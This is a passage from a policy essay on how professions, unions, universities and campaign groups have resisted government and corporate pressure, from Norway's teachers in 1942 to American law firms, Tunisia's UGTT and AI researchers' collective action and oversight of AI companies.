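Norway's teachers defeated a similar takeover. Vidkun Quisling, who headed the government under the German occupation, created a new teachers' union on 5 February 1942 and ordered every teacher to join. An underground group in Oslo circulated a short statement of refusal for each teacher to copy out and mail to the authorities with their name and address. Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database estimates that between 8,000 and 10,000 of the country's 12,000 teachers sent it, or at least two-thirds of the profession. Other counts are higher. The Zinn Education Project's *Norwegian Teachers Resist Nazi Curriculum* gives 12,000 out of 14,000, and Time magazine put the share who refused to join at about 98%.

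Quisling closed the schools for a month. Teachers held classes in private, and 200,000 parents wrote letters of protest. The government then arrested about 1,000 male teachers. Guards starved and mistreated them to make them withdraw their own letters, but only 32 did, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian group. In April, 499 of the arrested teachers arrived at a labour camp near Kirkenes in the Arctic, where at least one died. Underground organisations kept paying the prisoners' salaries. In mid-May word reached the camp that the education ministry had given up on its union, and by early November all the surviving prisoners were home.

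The teachers had agreed in advance to refuse four things, according to a Gene Sharp pamphlet cited by the Future of Freedom Foundation: declaring loyalty to Quisling's party, teaching its propaganda, obeying orders from outside the school authorities and helping its youth movement. When the order came, they didn't have to debate whether to refuse a compulsory union. The identical letters also helped, because each teacher took the same risk and the police couldn't easily pick out ringleaders. Couriers carried messages written in invisible ink or hidden in matchboxes, according to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

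The clergy resisted alongside them. The bishops resigned partly in protest at Quisling's youth movement, which he had also made compulsory. All seven left at the end of February, and most parish clergy followed, according to the blog post *1942 norway* (2013). They gave up their state posts but went on serving their congregations.

Circumstances made resistance easier for Norwegian teachers than for German doctors, so it would be unfair to conclude that the teachers were braver. Norwegians were resisting a foreign occupation, and few of them supported Quisling's party. His order reached every teacher on the same day, whereas the first German measures singled out a minority of doctors and rewarded many of the others. The schools also could not run without the teachers. A government with good AI tutors could have kept the schools open, though parents might have objected just as loudly.

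### Turkey and Hungary

Recent governments have weakened professions by changing the rules of membership. Until 2020, each Turkish province had at most one bar association, which every practising lawyer there had to join. That July, parliament allowed groups of at least 2,000 lawyers to form rival bars in any province with more than 5,000 lawyers. Only Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir had that many, and their bars were among President Erdoğan's more persistent critics. Nearly all of the country's 80 bars opposed the change.

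The same law changed the voting in the national union of bars, which probably mattered more. Each bar used to send two delegates, plus one for every 300 members. Now it sends its president and three delegates, plus one for every 5,000 members. A bar with 45,000 members, roughly the size of Istanbul's, went from about 150 votes to 13, while a bar with 90 members gets four. Each of the large bar's votes represents about 3,500 lawyers, compared with about 23 for the small bar.

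Even so, the government didn't win control. The second bars in Istanbul and Ankara stayed much smaller than the originals. Many lawyers thought the union's president was too friendly to the government, and in December 2021 the delegates, voting under the new rules, replaced him with the head of the original Ankara bar. The courts may be the greater threat. In March 2025 an Istanbul court ordered the removal of the city's elected bar president and board over a statement about two journalists killed in Syria.

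Doctors in Hungary had to belong to the Hungarian Medical Chamber to practise, and in early 2023 the chamber was organising them against a reform of out-of-hours care. On 28 February the government rushed a law through parliament that ended compulsory membership and moved ethics cases to a state council. Members had about a month to say whether they wanted to stay, and a large majority, more than 30,000, chose to do so.

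The chamber could now say that its members had chosen to join, which made it harder to dismiss as a club for its officials. But it had lost its authority over doctors who misbehave, and it has to persuade each new graduate to join. Pinochet did much the same to Chile's professional associations in 1981. Chile's medical association campaigned against doctors who helped torturers after it had lost its legal powers, so a profession can survive this treatment if its members care enough. Compulsory membership brings in money and numbers, but the government that grants it can take it away whenever it chooses.

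### The American law firms

The United States has no national register of lawyers for a president to purge, because each state licenses its own, usually through its highest court. In March and April 2025, Donald Trump instead signed orders against law firms that had employed or represented people he regarded as enemies. Washington law firms depend on their security clearances, their entry to federal buildings and their clients. The orders targeted all three, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*.

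Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the president's orders against them. Four different judges ruled in the firms' favour, and none of the four orders took effect. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Howell wrote that no president had issued such orders against a law firm before. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates described a series of orders against firms that had not bowed to the administration's "political orthodoxy".

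At least nine other firms settled. They promised free legal work for causes the White House supports, worth nearly $1 billion by the White House's count, according to an ABC report carried by the broadcaster WHIO.

On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court that it wanted to drop its appeals. This would have left the four rulings in place, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* explains. Several news articles called the decision a major victory for the firms. The department reversed it less than 24 hours after telling the court, without giving a reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ reverses course and will defend Trump executive orders targeting law firms* (2026).

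Three judges heard the case on 14 May. The government's lawyer argued that the president is entitled to decide who gets a security clearance and to investigate discrimination, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that lawyers can't represent clients properly while "walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals". Clement is a conservative who supports a strong presidency, as KJZZ's *Conservative super-lawyer squares up for his latest Supreme Court argument* (2026) notes, so it is hard to dismiss the case as partisan. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that the judges had still not ruled by 19 November, when Clement said he could imagine the administration taking the case to the Supreme Court.

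The firms that settled have had mixed results. The deals have cost them less money than the headline figure suggests. Kirkland & Ellis pledged $125 million of free work but had given federal agencies only $11.8 million's worth by November 2026, and had declined some requests, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026), which counts ten settlements rather than nine. But prominent lawyers left several of the firms in protest, and the deals didn't end the pressure. In July the Justice Department subpoenaed the nine firms, and the four that had sued, for their communications with Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026), which is scathing about the settlements, quotes a New York Times report that some of the firms feared a fresh order if they fought the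 subpoenas. *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the White House in November to produce records on the orders and the deals, so more detail may come out.

The public has also lost free legal help. Paul Weiss, one of the firms that settled, used to give free advice to the president's opponents. Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026), summarising another New York Times report, says that such firms now stay out of fights with the president. The administration got this result without having to defend an order against them in court.

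### Why most of the firms settled

A firm could have wanted to resist and still have settled, so the split need not reflect differences in courage. Suppose that settling does a firm 10 units of harm, counting lost money, reputation and staff together. Resisting does 30 units of harm if the firm is more or less alone, because clients and partners leave for rivals on good terms with the government. If enough others resist, it does only 5, because clients have nowhere safer to go.

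| Cost to one firm | Enough others resist | Too few others resist |
|---|---|---|
| It resists | 5 | 30 |
| It settles | 10 | 10 |

A firm should resist if it expects the others to resist, since 5 is less than 10, and settle if it expects them to settle. It is stable for all the firms to resist or for all of them to settle, because in either case no firm gains by switching alone. Economists call this a coordination game. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by giving in, whatever the others do.

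Let *p* be the probability that enough others will resist. Resisting then costs 5*p* + 30(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the 10 it costs to settle only if *p* is above 80%. So a firm that sees a 70% chance that enough others will resist should still settle.

Suppose there are thirteen firms, the number that sued or settled by the usual count, and a firm is safe if at least six of the other twelve resist. If a firm thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of resisting, independently of the rest, the chance that at least six resist is about 61%, and it should settle. If it thinks each has a 60% chance, that chance rises to about 84%, and it should resist. A small change in what firms believe about each other can therefore switch the whole group between settling and resisting.

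If all thirteen resist, they lose a total of 65, and if all settle, they lose 130. If only four resist, which is too few to succeed, and the other nine settle, the total loss is 210, the worst of the three results.

The table leaves out how uncertain the real costs were. Perkins Coie and others warned that an order could drive away clients and the partners who bring in business, and potentially close a firm (Polantz, 2026, *Trump administration drops suits against law firms with ties to Democrats*). Paul Weiss's chairman told his staff in March 2025 that competitors were already trying to recruit its clients and lawyers. But the four firms that sued are still in business, and the early court wins should have made resistance look less costly. If resisting alone costs 15 instead of 30, a firm needs to be only 50% sure that others will resist too. Yet most of the settlements came after a judge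 first blocked the order against Perkins Coie, so the firms either didn't trust the courts to protect their business or had other reasons to settle. Some may have calculated that free legal work would cost them little, and others may have had clients who insisted on settling.

Support doesn't help much if it arrives after the target has decided whether to give way. More than 500 law firms signed a court brief for Perkins Coie in April 2025, but hardly any of the largest did, and several big firms had already settled. Law firms filed another joint brief in April 2026, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026). The Norwegian teachers agreed beforehand on what they would do, and their example is the main reason to consider mutual-defence agreements before anyone needs them.

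### Could AI researchers act as a profession?

AI researchers have none of a profession's four powers. No association decides who may train a model or bars anyone from the field for training a dangerous one, and no law requires a researcher's signature before a company releases it. But their skills are scarce, and Forethought infers from their salaries that they have a lot of bargaining power. It proposes a coalition of employees at AI companies who would draw red lines around certain uses of their work and enforce them with boycotts. Members would pledge individually, which Forethought says would avoid antitrust problems.

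The proposal is inspired by the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. The federation supported the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian rather than military control. Its public count of the world's nuclear weapons later became a standard reference.

The atomic scientists' record is mixed. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on public terms. The petition probably didn't reach him before Hiroshima, and by then the army had the bomb and no longer needed the signatories' consent. The scientists had more success a few months later, when Congress had to write a law on atomic energy, which it didn't understand. But the civilian control they helped win didn't stop the arms race. In 1949 the government's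 panel of scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman went ahead anyway.

AI workers have already tried refusing. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. A boycott at one company can stop a job only if few other companies are able to do it. The largest collective threat to quit by AI staff so far, at OpenAI in 2023, got the company's chief executive reinstated.

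### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI progress.

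The law firms faced the same problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. The remedy depends on whether it really is one. If a company would prefer to slow down once its rivals do, good information about them could be enough, but if it would rather race ahead while they wait, somebody has to enforce the agreement. The signatories' request for technical tools as well as governance makes sense in either case, since assurance and enforcement both depend on being able to see what other companies are doing.

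The letter is weak evidence that AI researchers can act independently of their employers, because nobody who signed it was defying one. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. None of this makes the request a bad one, and employers' approval may have been necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

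The signatories also didn't commit to doing anything themselves. A Norwegian teacher's letter told the government what the teacher would refuse to do, while *Pacing the Frontier* asks someone else to act and doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, an enthusiastic supporter, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this narrow request allowed people with different views of the risk to sign. The Decoder found that some of them disagree sharply. One Google employee thinks deliberate pacing could easily do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan in place than see people panic.

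Still, the letter gives its signatories a public list of colleagues who share a concern, which the law firms lacked in March 2025. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. Common knowledge raises *p* in the coordination game.

A pledge could build on the list. Researchers might promise to stop work on, say, a model with a secret loyalty, but only once 500 people at three or more companies have made the same promise. Nobody would have to resist alone, so the cost of 30 would mostly disappear. Such a pledge would need careful legal work, because a promise that depends on other people's promises looks more like an agreement than the individual pledges Forethought has in mind. It would also have to be as specific as the teachers' four points,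 because a phrase like "irresponsible use" would start an argument when people needed to act.

### How long their refusal will count

The companies are trying to automate the work that gives these researchers their leverage. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude now writes more than 80% of its internal code, Axios reports. Research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results, so people may still do more than a fifth of the work.

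The earlier model of refusal gives a rough estimate of how quickly researchers could lose their leverage. Suppose that a company needs 80% of its normal research output to keep up with its rivals and that AI does half the work today. Two in five researchers would then have to refuse to work to hold the company back. If the human share of the work halves every year, all of them would have to refuse after about 16 months. If it halves every six months, that point comes after about eight. These inputs are guesses, and a few people may keep a veto for longer because they approve training runs or hold the passwords. But if researchers wait for clearer evidence of danger, the company may no longer need their cooperation by the time they have it.

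They could use the time to secure a legal power while their labour is still scarce. A licensing law might require a company to get a qualified engineer to sign a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) before a large training run or a release. The company couldn't dismiss the engineer for refusing. Like the magistrates' veto over arrests, the engineer's veto would survive automation, as long as the engineer had time and independent help to check the work.

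Licensing has a poor record in software. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Hardly any employer or law required the licence, so engineers had little reason to take the exam. A law requiring a licence for work on frontier models could give them one, but it would also create a register, and the government that keeps the register could strike off engineers who refuse to approve a military system. AI companies might also try to control licensing by writing an exam that only their own staff can pass.

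One partial defence is for several states or countries to license engineers separately, as American states license lawyers, so that no single government could purge the whole profession. Companies would probably look for the most lenient register, so the law would also have to specify which licences count for which models and let someone other than the company choose who signs.

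## What unions, universities and campaign groups can do

Few unions, universities or campaign groups have a legal veto like a doctor's or a magistrate's, so they need other kinds of leverage. A union can call a strike, a university can publish research that a ministry or company dislikes, and a campaign group can sue or obtain and publish documents. Governments and companies can usually weaken these institutions without banning them, because most depend on money or permission that someone else controls.

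### How a union settled Tunisia's crisis

Like Solidarity in Poland, the Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT) was always more than a workers' organisation. It helped win independence from France, and in 2013 it probably saved the country's new democracy for a time. Tunisians had overthrown a dictator in 2011, but gunmen had since killed two politicians. The opposition accused Ennahda, the Islamist party leading the government, of packing the civil service with its supporters. A draft constitution published in June 2013 left out compromises that some opposition members thought they had agreed.

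That summer the UGTT joined the employers' confederation, the bar association and the Tunisian Human Rights League in what became known as the National Dialogue Quartet. *How a Leftist Labor Union Helped Force Tunisia's Political Settlement* (Chayes, 2014) describes the "Road Map" they put to the parties. The cabinet would resign and a nonpartisan prime minister would form a new one, the country would get an independent election commission, and the elected assembly would amend and approve the constitution. Only parties with seats in the assembly could take part in the talks, which respected the election result, but each got two representatives whatever its size.

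When party leaders arrived to sign in October, some were shocked that they would have to do it in front of television cameras. Ennahda's leader, Rached Ghannouchi, refused, and the union's head, Houcine Abbassi, argued with him offstage for three hours. Ghannouchi then signed, but added that the text was only a basis for discussion, so the other parties demanded that the prime minister promise in writing to resign. Getting that promise took three more weeks, and agreeing on his successor took another seven. The assembly passed the constitution in late January 2014, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee (2015) later gave the Quartet the Peace Prize.

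The UGTT had more than half a million dues-paying members, about 5% of the population, and a branch in every province. It could bring the economy to a halt, and Abbassi had spent years in wage negotiations. The employers joined forces with the union for the first time since independence, so nobody could dismiss the Quartet as a project of the left. The bar had opposed the French and both dictators who followed, and its president told Chayes that its democratic bylaws had "vaccinated" it against co-optation. The League was the first independent human rights association in the Arab world.

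Ennahda also had other reasons to settle. Nearly a third of the assembly's members were on a sit-in strike, foreign lenders had suspended loans, and Egypt's army had just overthrown an elected Islamist president and was killing his supporters. The four organisations would probably have won much smaller concessions from a party that felt safe.

### Why the Quartet could not stop Saied

On 25 July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister. The UGTT, the country's main trade union federation, gave him cautious support, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Between Resistance and Fragmentation*. One poll that week found 87% of Tunisians in favour of his actions. The union was also an old rival of Ennahda, the largest party in the suspended parliament. In June 2022 the UGTT held a national strike, mainly against feared subsidy cuts and wage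 freezes. But when Saied held a referendum on a constitution that gave him sweeping powers, the union feared dividing its members, so it didn't tell them to boycott the vote. Yerkes (2022) judged that no civil society group had swayed Saied at all.

The union tried to repeat the Quartet's 2013 mediation. Al-Shorouk reports that Saied refused the union's calls for a national dialogue in December 2022. In January 2023 the union launched a "national salvation" initiative with the lawyers, the League and a group that works on economic and social rights. The employers stayed out, and TIMEP, a Middle East think tank, says their reasons are officially unknown. The Quartet had mediated between parties that couldn't govern without each other, but Saied thought he could govern alone, so he saw no need for a mediator.

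The union had also damaged itself when its 2021 congress scrapped term limits that would have applied to many of its top officials. The decision split the leadership and helped Saied portray them as a self-serving elite. The union had done better under the previous dictator, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali. He co-opted some of the national leaders, but the regional branches stayed militant, and in 2005 the union turned down the seats he offered it in a new upper chamber.

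In July 2025 a three-day transport strike shut down large parts of the economy. Saied's government responded by ending secondments that let union officials do union work while on the public payroll. It also threatened to stop deducting union dues automatically from public-sector wages, which would force the union to collect them member by member. The UGTT then called a general strike for 21 January 2026, but its leader, Noureddine Taboubi, resigned four weeks beforehand. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) reports that nobody filed the strike notice in time, so the union had to postpone. Taboubi took his job back on 15 January.

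Marzouk (2026) reports in *Ugtt : grève générale maintenue, libération des syndicalistes exigée* that in September the UGTT reaffirmed its plan for a general strike and demanded the release of jailed unionists. The union's private-sector department called a national day of anger for 25 November, according to Réalités' *Tunisie : l’UGTT appelle à une journée de colère des travailleurs* (2026).

The League is worse off. It had outlasted two dictatorships, but in April 2026 a court suspended it for a month at the government's request. Human Rights Watch's *Tunisia Suspends Rights Groups That Shaped Its Democracy* (2026) reports that officials had earlier complained about how the League declared foreign funding and kept its registers, and that the League says it fixed those problems on time. The Los Angeles Times' *Tunisia suspends one of Africa’s oldest rights groups as crackdown widens* (2026)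 notes that Saied often describes foreign money as a threat to the country. Human Rights Watch's *We Are Living on Borrowed Time* (2026) calls the whole campaign an attempt to shut down civil society. By September the authorities had prosecuted at least 47 people linked to non-governmental groups, and courts had sentenced at least 14 to prison, according to allAfrica's *Tunisia Accused of Shutting Down Civil Society Through Sweeping Crackdown* (2026).

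If the UGTT had struck in July 2021, before Saied replaced the constitution, the strike might have collapsed within days because 87% of people supported what he had done. The union could more easily have made its support conditional, by naming a date for parliament's return and saying what it would do if he missed it. Strikes lose force as AI takes over the work, so a union in a more automated country would have less time to change its mind.

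### Bargaining over information

Workers who can no longer stop production may still write, record and discover things that AI companies want. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. The writers had a union and a known group of employers to negotiate with, but most people whose work ends up in training data have neither.

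Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others form joint ventures to bargain over their information. They start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting insights from documents have kept the price up, but AI removes much of that effort. Everyone can then use what is public, but those with the most capital can do the most with it, so Vincent and colleagues doubt that openness alone spreads power. They want trusted representatives to hold information for large groups and negotiate who may use it, for what, at what price and with what duty to report back.

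An invented example shows why bargaining together could pay. A hundred local newspapers have archives that partly overlap, and an AI company values any *n* of them at 5√*n* million dollars. All hundred are worth $50 million to it, and 99 are worth about $49.75 million. A newspaper that bargains alone can't get more than about $250,000, because that is all the value the company would lose by doing without its archive. A hundred separate deals therefore come to about $25 million at most. A joint venture can withhold the full $50 million of value. But if twenty newspapers break away and sell first, the company already has $22.4 million of that value, and the other eighty can withhold only $27.6 million.

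Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle, because a court might treat newspapers that agree on terms as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to publish a "safe harbour", a rule that such ventures are legal. The ventures would also have to block companies from scraping the same material, and they would need better estimates of how much a dataset improves a model.

Even with all this in place, the proposal may do more for incomes than for the balance of power. Companies have already trained on a great deal of existing text, so the leverage comes mostly from new information. The largest developers can also afford licence fees more easily than their smaller rivals can. The proposal's use of private information in tests is a more promising way to check power. A model can't have memorised records it wasn't trained on, so a group of hospitals with unpublished cases could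 find out whether a medical model works as well as its developer says. They could keep doing so however capable AI becomes, provided they never hand over the test cases.

### Harvard and Columbia

Academics with tenure can publish findings that embarrass a government or a company without risking their jobs. Their universities are easier to threaten because they need research grants, visas for foreign students and favourable tax treatment. The Trump administration used all three to put pressure on universities in 2025.

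In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of grants and contracts at Columbia University, which it accused of tolerating antisemitic harassment. In July Columbia agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims about the treatment of Jewish employees, and got most of the grants back. The settlement bars the government from dictating hiring, admissions or academic speech, but it also requires Columbia to hand over admissions data, review its Middle East programmes and answer to an outside monitor.

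Harvard received a longer list of demands in April, including an outside audit of the range of opinion among its staff and students. It refused, and the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. Harvard sued. On 3 September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was illegal, partly because it punished Harvard for speech protected by the Constitution. The government appealed in December. In February 2026 Trump said he wanted $1 billion from Harvard, and the Justice Department sued the university to obtain admissions records.

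Like the law firms that fought, Harvard won its first case but stayed under pressure. Its endowment of more than $50 billion was over three times the size of Columbia's, which made a long fight easier, although donors restrict how universities can use much of their endowments. That wealth can also be targeted, as it was in July 2025, when Congress raised the tax on the richest university endowments' investment income from 1.4% to 8%. Harvard's court ruling was about grants and does not reverse that increase.

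Universities have found it easier to turn down new funding than to withstand cuts to the funding they already have. In October 2025 the Trump administration offered nine universities preferential treatment for funding if they signed a "compact" on admissions, tuition fees and campus speech. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused first, and six others followed within weeks. They were giving up money they didn't yet have, and each refusal made the next one less conspicuous.

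### Who pays for AI research

A university that wants to study frontier AI usually needs help from the companies that build it. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI research in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, which includes a lot besides research.

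Those numbers show how far industry dominates the field, but not what share of university research it pays for. A full count would require universities to disclose every gift and donated computing hour. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla came closer in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which examined AI professors at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could trace, about half had received money directly from large technology companies. The sample is small and limited to elite departments, and the study counts a professor with one modest grant the same as one whose whole lab depends on a company.

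Industry money is more likely to influence which questions academics study than what they conclude, and plenty of academics who take it publish results that companies dislike. Academics at the workshop that Ibison describes said that companies steer research through their control of funding and resources. They added that public money often stops before anyone puts the results to use, which leaves companies to decide what happens next. A university could limit this influence by disclosing all gifts of money and computing time, and by keeping enough computers of its own to finish a study if a company withdraws.

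### What campaign groups can start

Campaign groups can cause expensive delays, even though they have no labour to withdraw. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points to the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to pauses in building data centres. Local officials often have a say over the land, water and electricity a data centre needs, so residents can hold up a project that the national government supports, though the company can still build somewhere else.

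Groups have more influence when they all ask for the same simple thing. Participants in the British workshop credited the UK's Online Safety Act partly to the demand that platforms accept a "duty of care". Bereaved parents, fraud victims and campaigners against disinformation could all support that demand. The workshop participants couldn't name an equivalent one for AI.

Legal costs can easily weaken a small group. A group with three employees may have to drop everything else to respond to a subpoena, which costs a company with a large legal department very little. In 2025, while OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. The question had some basis in the case of Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side (and later helped to organise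 the *Pacing the Frontier* letter). But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, said that insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

Campaigners can also go to court. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

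California's unfair competition law lets a judge stop a business practice that no other statute forbids. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Non-profits may be able to meet that test, since California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight the practice. It will be harder to convince a judge that building a model is unfair before the model has caused harm. The companies know about the danger, since their leaders have warned of it, but those leaders also say they are working to reduce it. Judges also tend to leave complicated economic policy to legislatures, and halting frontier AI would be a major policy decision. Even if a court ordered a halt, developers outside the case could carry on.

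The plaintiffs will probably not get the halt they want. But if the case survives the first motions to dismiss, they could demand internal documents that might be useful, as OpenAI did from its critics.

### Watching how governments use AI

AI companies can refuse to sell to a government, or set conditions. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its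 own deal with the department.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law.

The department had a reasonable argument that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide how to use lawful tools. People who welcome Anthropic's two limits might object to the limits another company would set. As with Project Maven, a rival was ready to take over the work.

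Companies also can't see much of what their government customers do. Forethought points out that these contracts often require "zero data retention", so the company keeps no record of what officials ask a model or what it answers. If a contract forbade domestic surveillance, the company might never learn that an agency was doing it anyway. Claude was reportedly used in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran.

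Forethought wants civil society to do more to monitor government, and describes an organisation that would do this systematically. Its staff would regularly file freedom-of-information requests for contracts, decisions to deploy AI and logs of its use. Software would track executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations, purchases and decisions to reclassify documents. The organisation would then publish the most important findings.

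Monitoring would be valuable largely because it would put routine documents side by side. Suppose an interior ministry buys software agents to handle detention cases. Three months later it cuts 400 clerks' posts, and then a two-page directive ends the rule that an officer must sign each detention order. None of these would make a newspaper's front page, but together they mean that nobody is left who could refuse to process an unlawful detention. A monitor looking for coalition substitution would notice this before the first unlawful detention happened.

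Ibison uses a British example to show why governments' own disclosures aren't enough. The UK has a public register of the algorithms its departments use, but a new batch of entries in late 2024 only raised the total from 9 to 23. Outsiders, rather than the government, revealed that the welfare department was using a biased fraud-detection system to check claims for advance payments.

American freedom-of-information law exempts classified material and trade secrets, and agencies often take months or years to reply. Most requests for details of one voluntary scheme, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, would fail. An executive order of June 2026 set up the scheme, which gives the government up to 30 days of early access to some frontier models. The models are chosen through a classified process, and officials showed the detailed rules to a few companies but won't publish them.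 Forethought worries that monitoring may make little difference in the end, but it proposes a law requiring agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. The evidence would then at least exist if a court, a congressional committee or a later government looked for it.

### AI that civil society runs itself

Allison Stanger, a political scientist, argues in the Bulletin that civil society should also set up its own AI infrastructure. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. The company set up the board in 2020 to review the platform's decisions about content, and funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that whoever creates an overseer also decides what it may review.

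Stanger would start with public libraries, which are local, trusted and used to sharing catalogues without a company in charge. Each could run a small AI system that draws on the library's collections, cites the box and folder behind every answer, and shuts down after a few years unless the board votes to renew it. Users could take their history to another provider. Operators could prove what software they were running without reading anyone's conversations. Anyone who wanted dangerous capabilities, such as help with pathogens, would have to prove who they were.

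She says such practices already work in Taiwan, but her main example doesn't fully support this. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 randomly recruited citizens to deliberate online about fraudulent advertisements, and the government put their concerns into law within months. The exercise is a good example of public consultation, but a ministry organised it, and it doesn't show that libraries can run AI systems people want to use.

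The obvious objection is cost. Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would need $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million per institution, and that the full version would need $50 billion to $75 billion over five. She points out that the full version's annual cost would be about 2% of what the industry now spends on infrastructure, but libraries don't have access to that money, so charitable funding is a better comparison. In 2023 a group of large American foundations committed more than $200 million to public-interest AI projects, and the first federation alone would cost at least five times as much. The European AI and Society Fund supports over 40 organisations with about €8 million.

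If the government paid instead, the libraries would depend on it for money, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the small federal agency that supports them. The libraries would also still depend on the industry for chips, and probably for the underlying models, since $10 million is far too little to train a frontier model.

Cheaper hardware may help. Stanger notes that laptops due in late 2026 can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which is large enough for a library's archive. A dozen libraries could try such a model for a small fraction of her budget and find out whether readers prefer it to the chatbot already on their phones.

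## Who should choose and pay an auditor

Campaign groups usually have to sue, or wait for a leak, to see a frontier developer's internal documents. Auditors can read those documents, test the models and interview staff with the developer's agreement, so they could become better informed than any other independent institution that watches AI companies. But most auditors work under an "auditee pays" arrangement, in which the organisation they examine chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Economists developed much of the theory of this problem by studying government regulators, who face similar temptations even though the companies they regulate don't hire them.

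### How regulators come to serve the regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana let lorries carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

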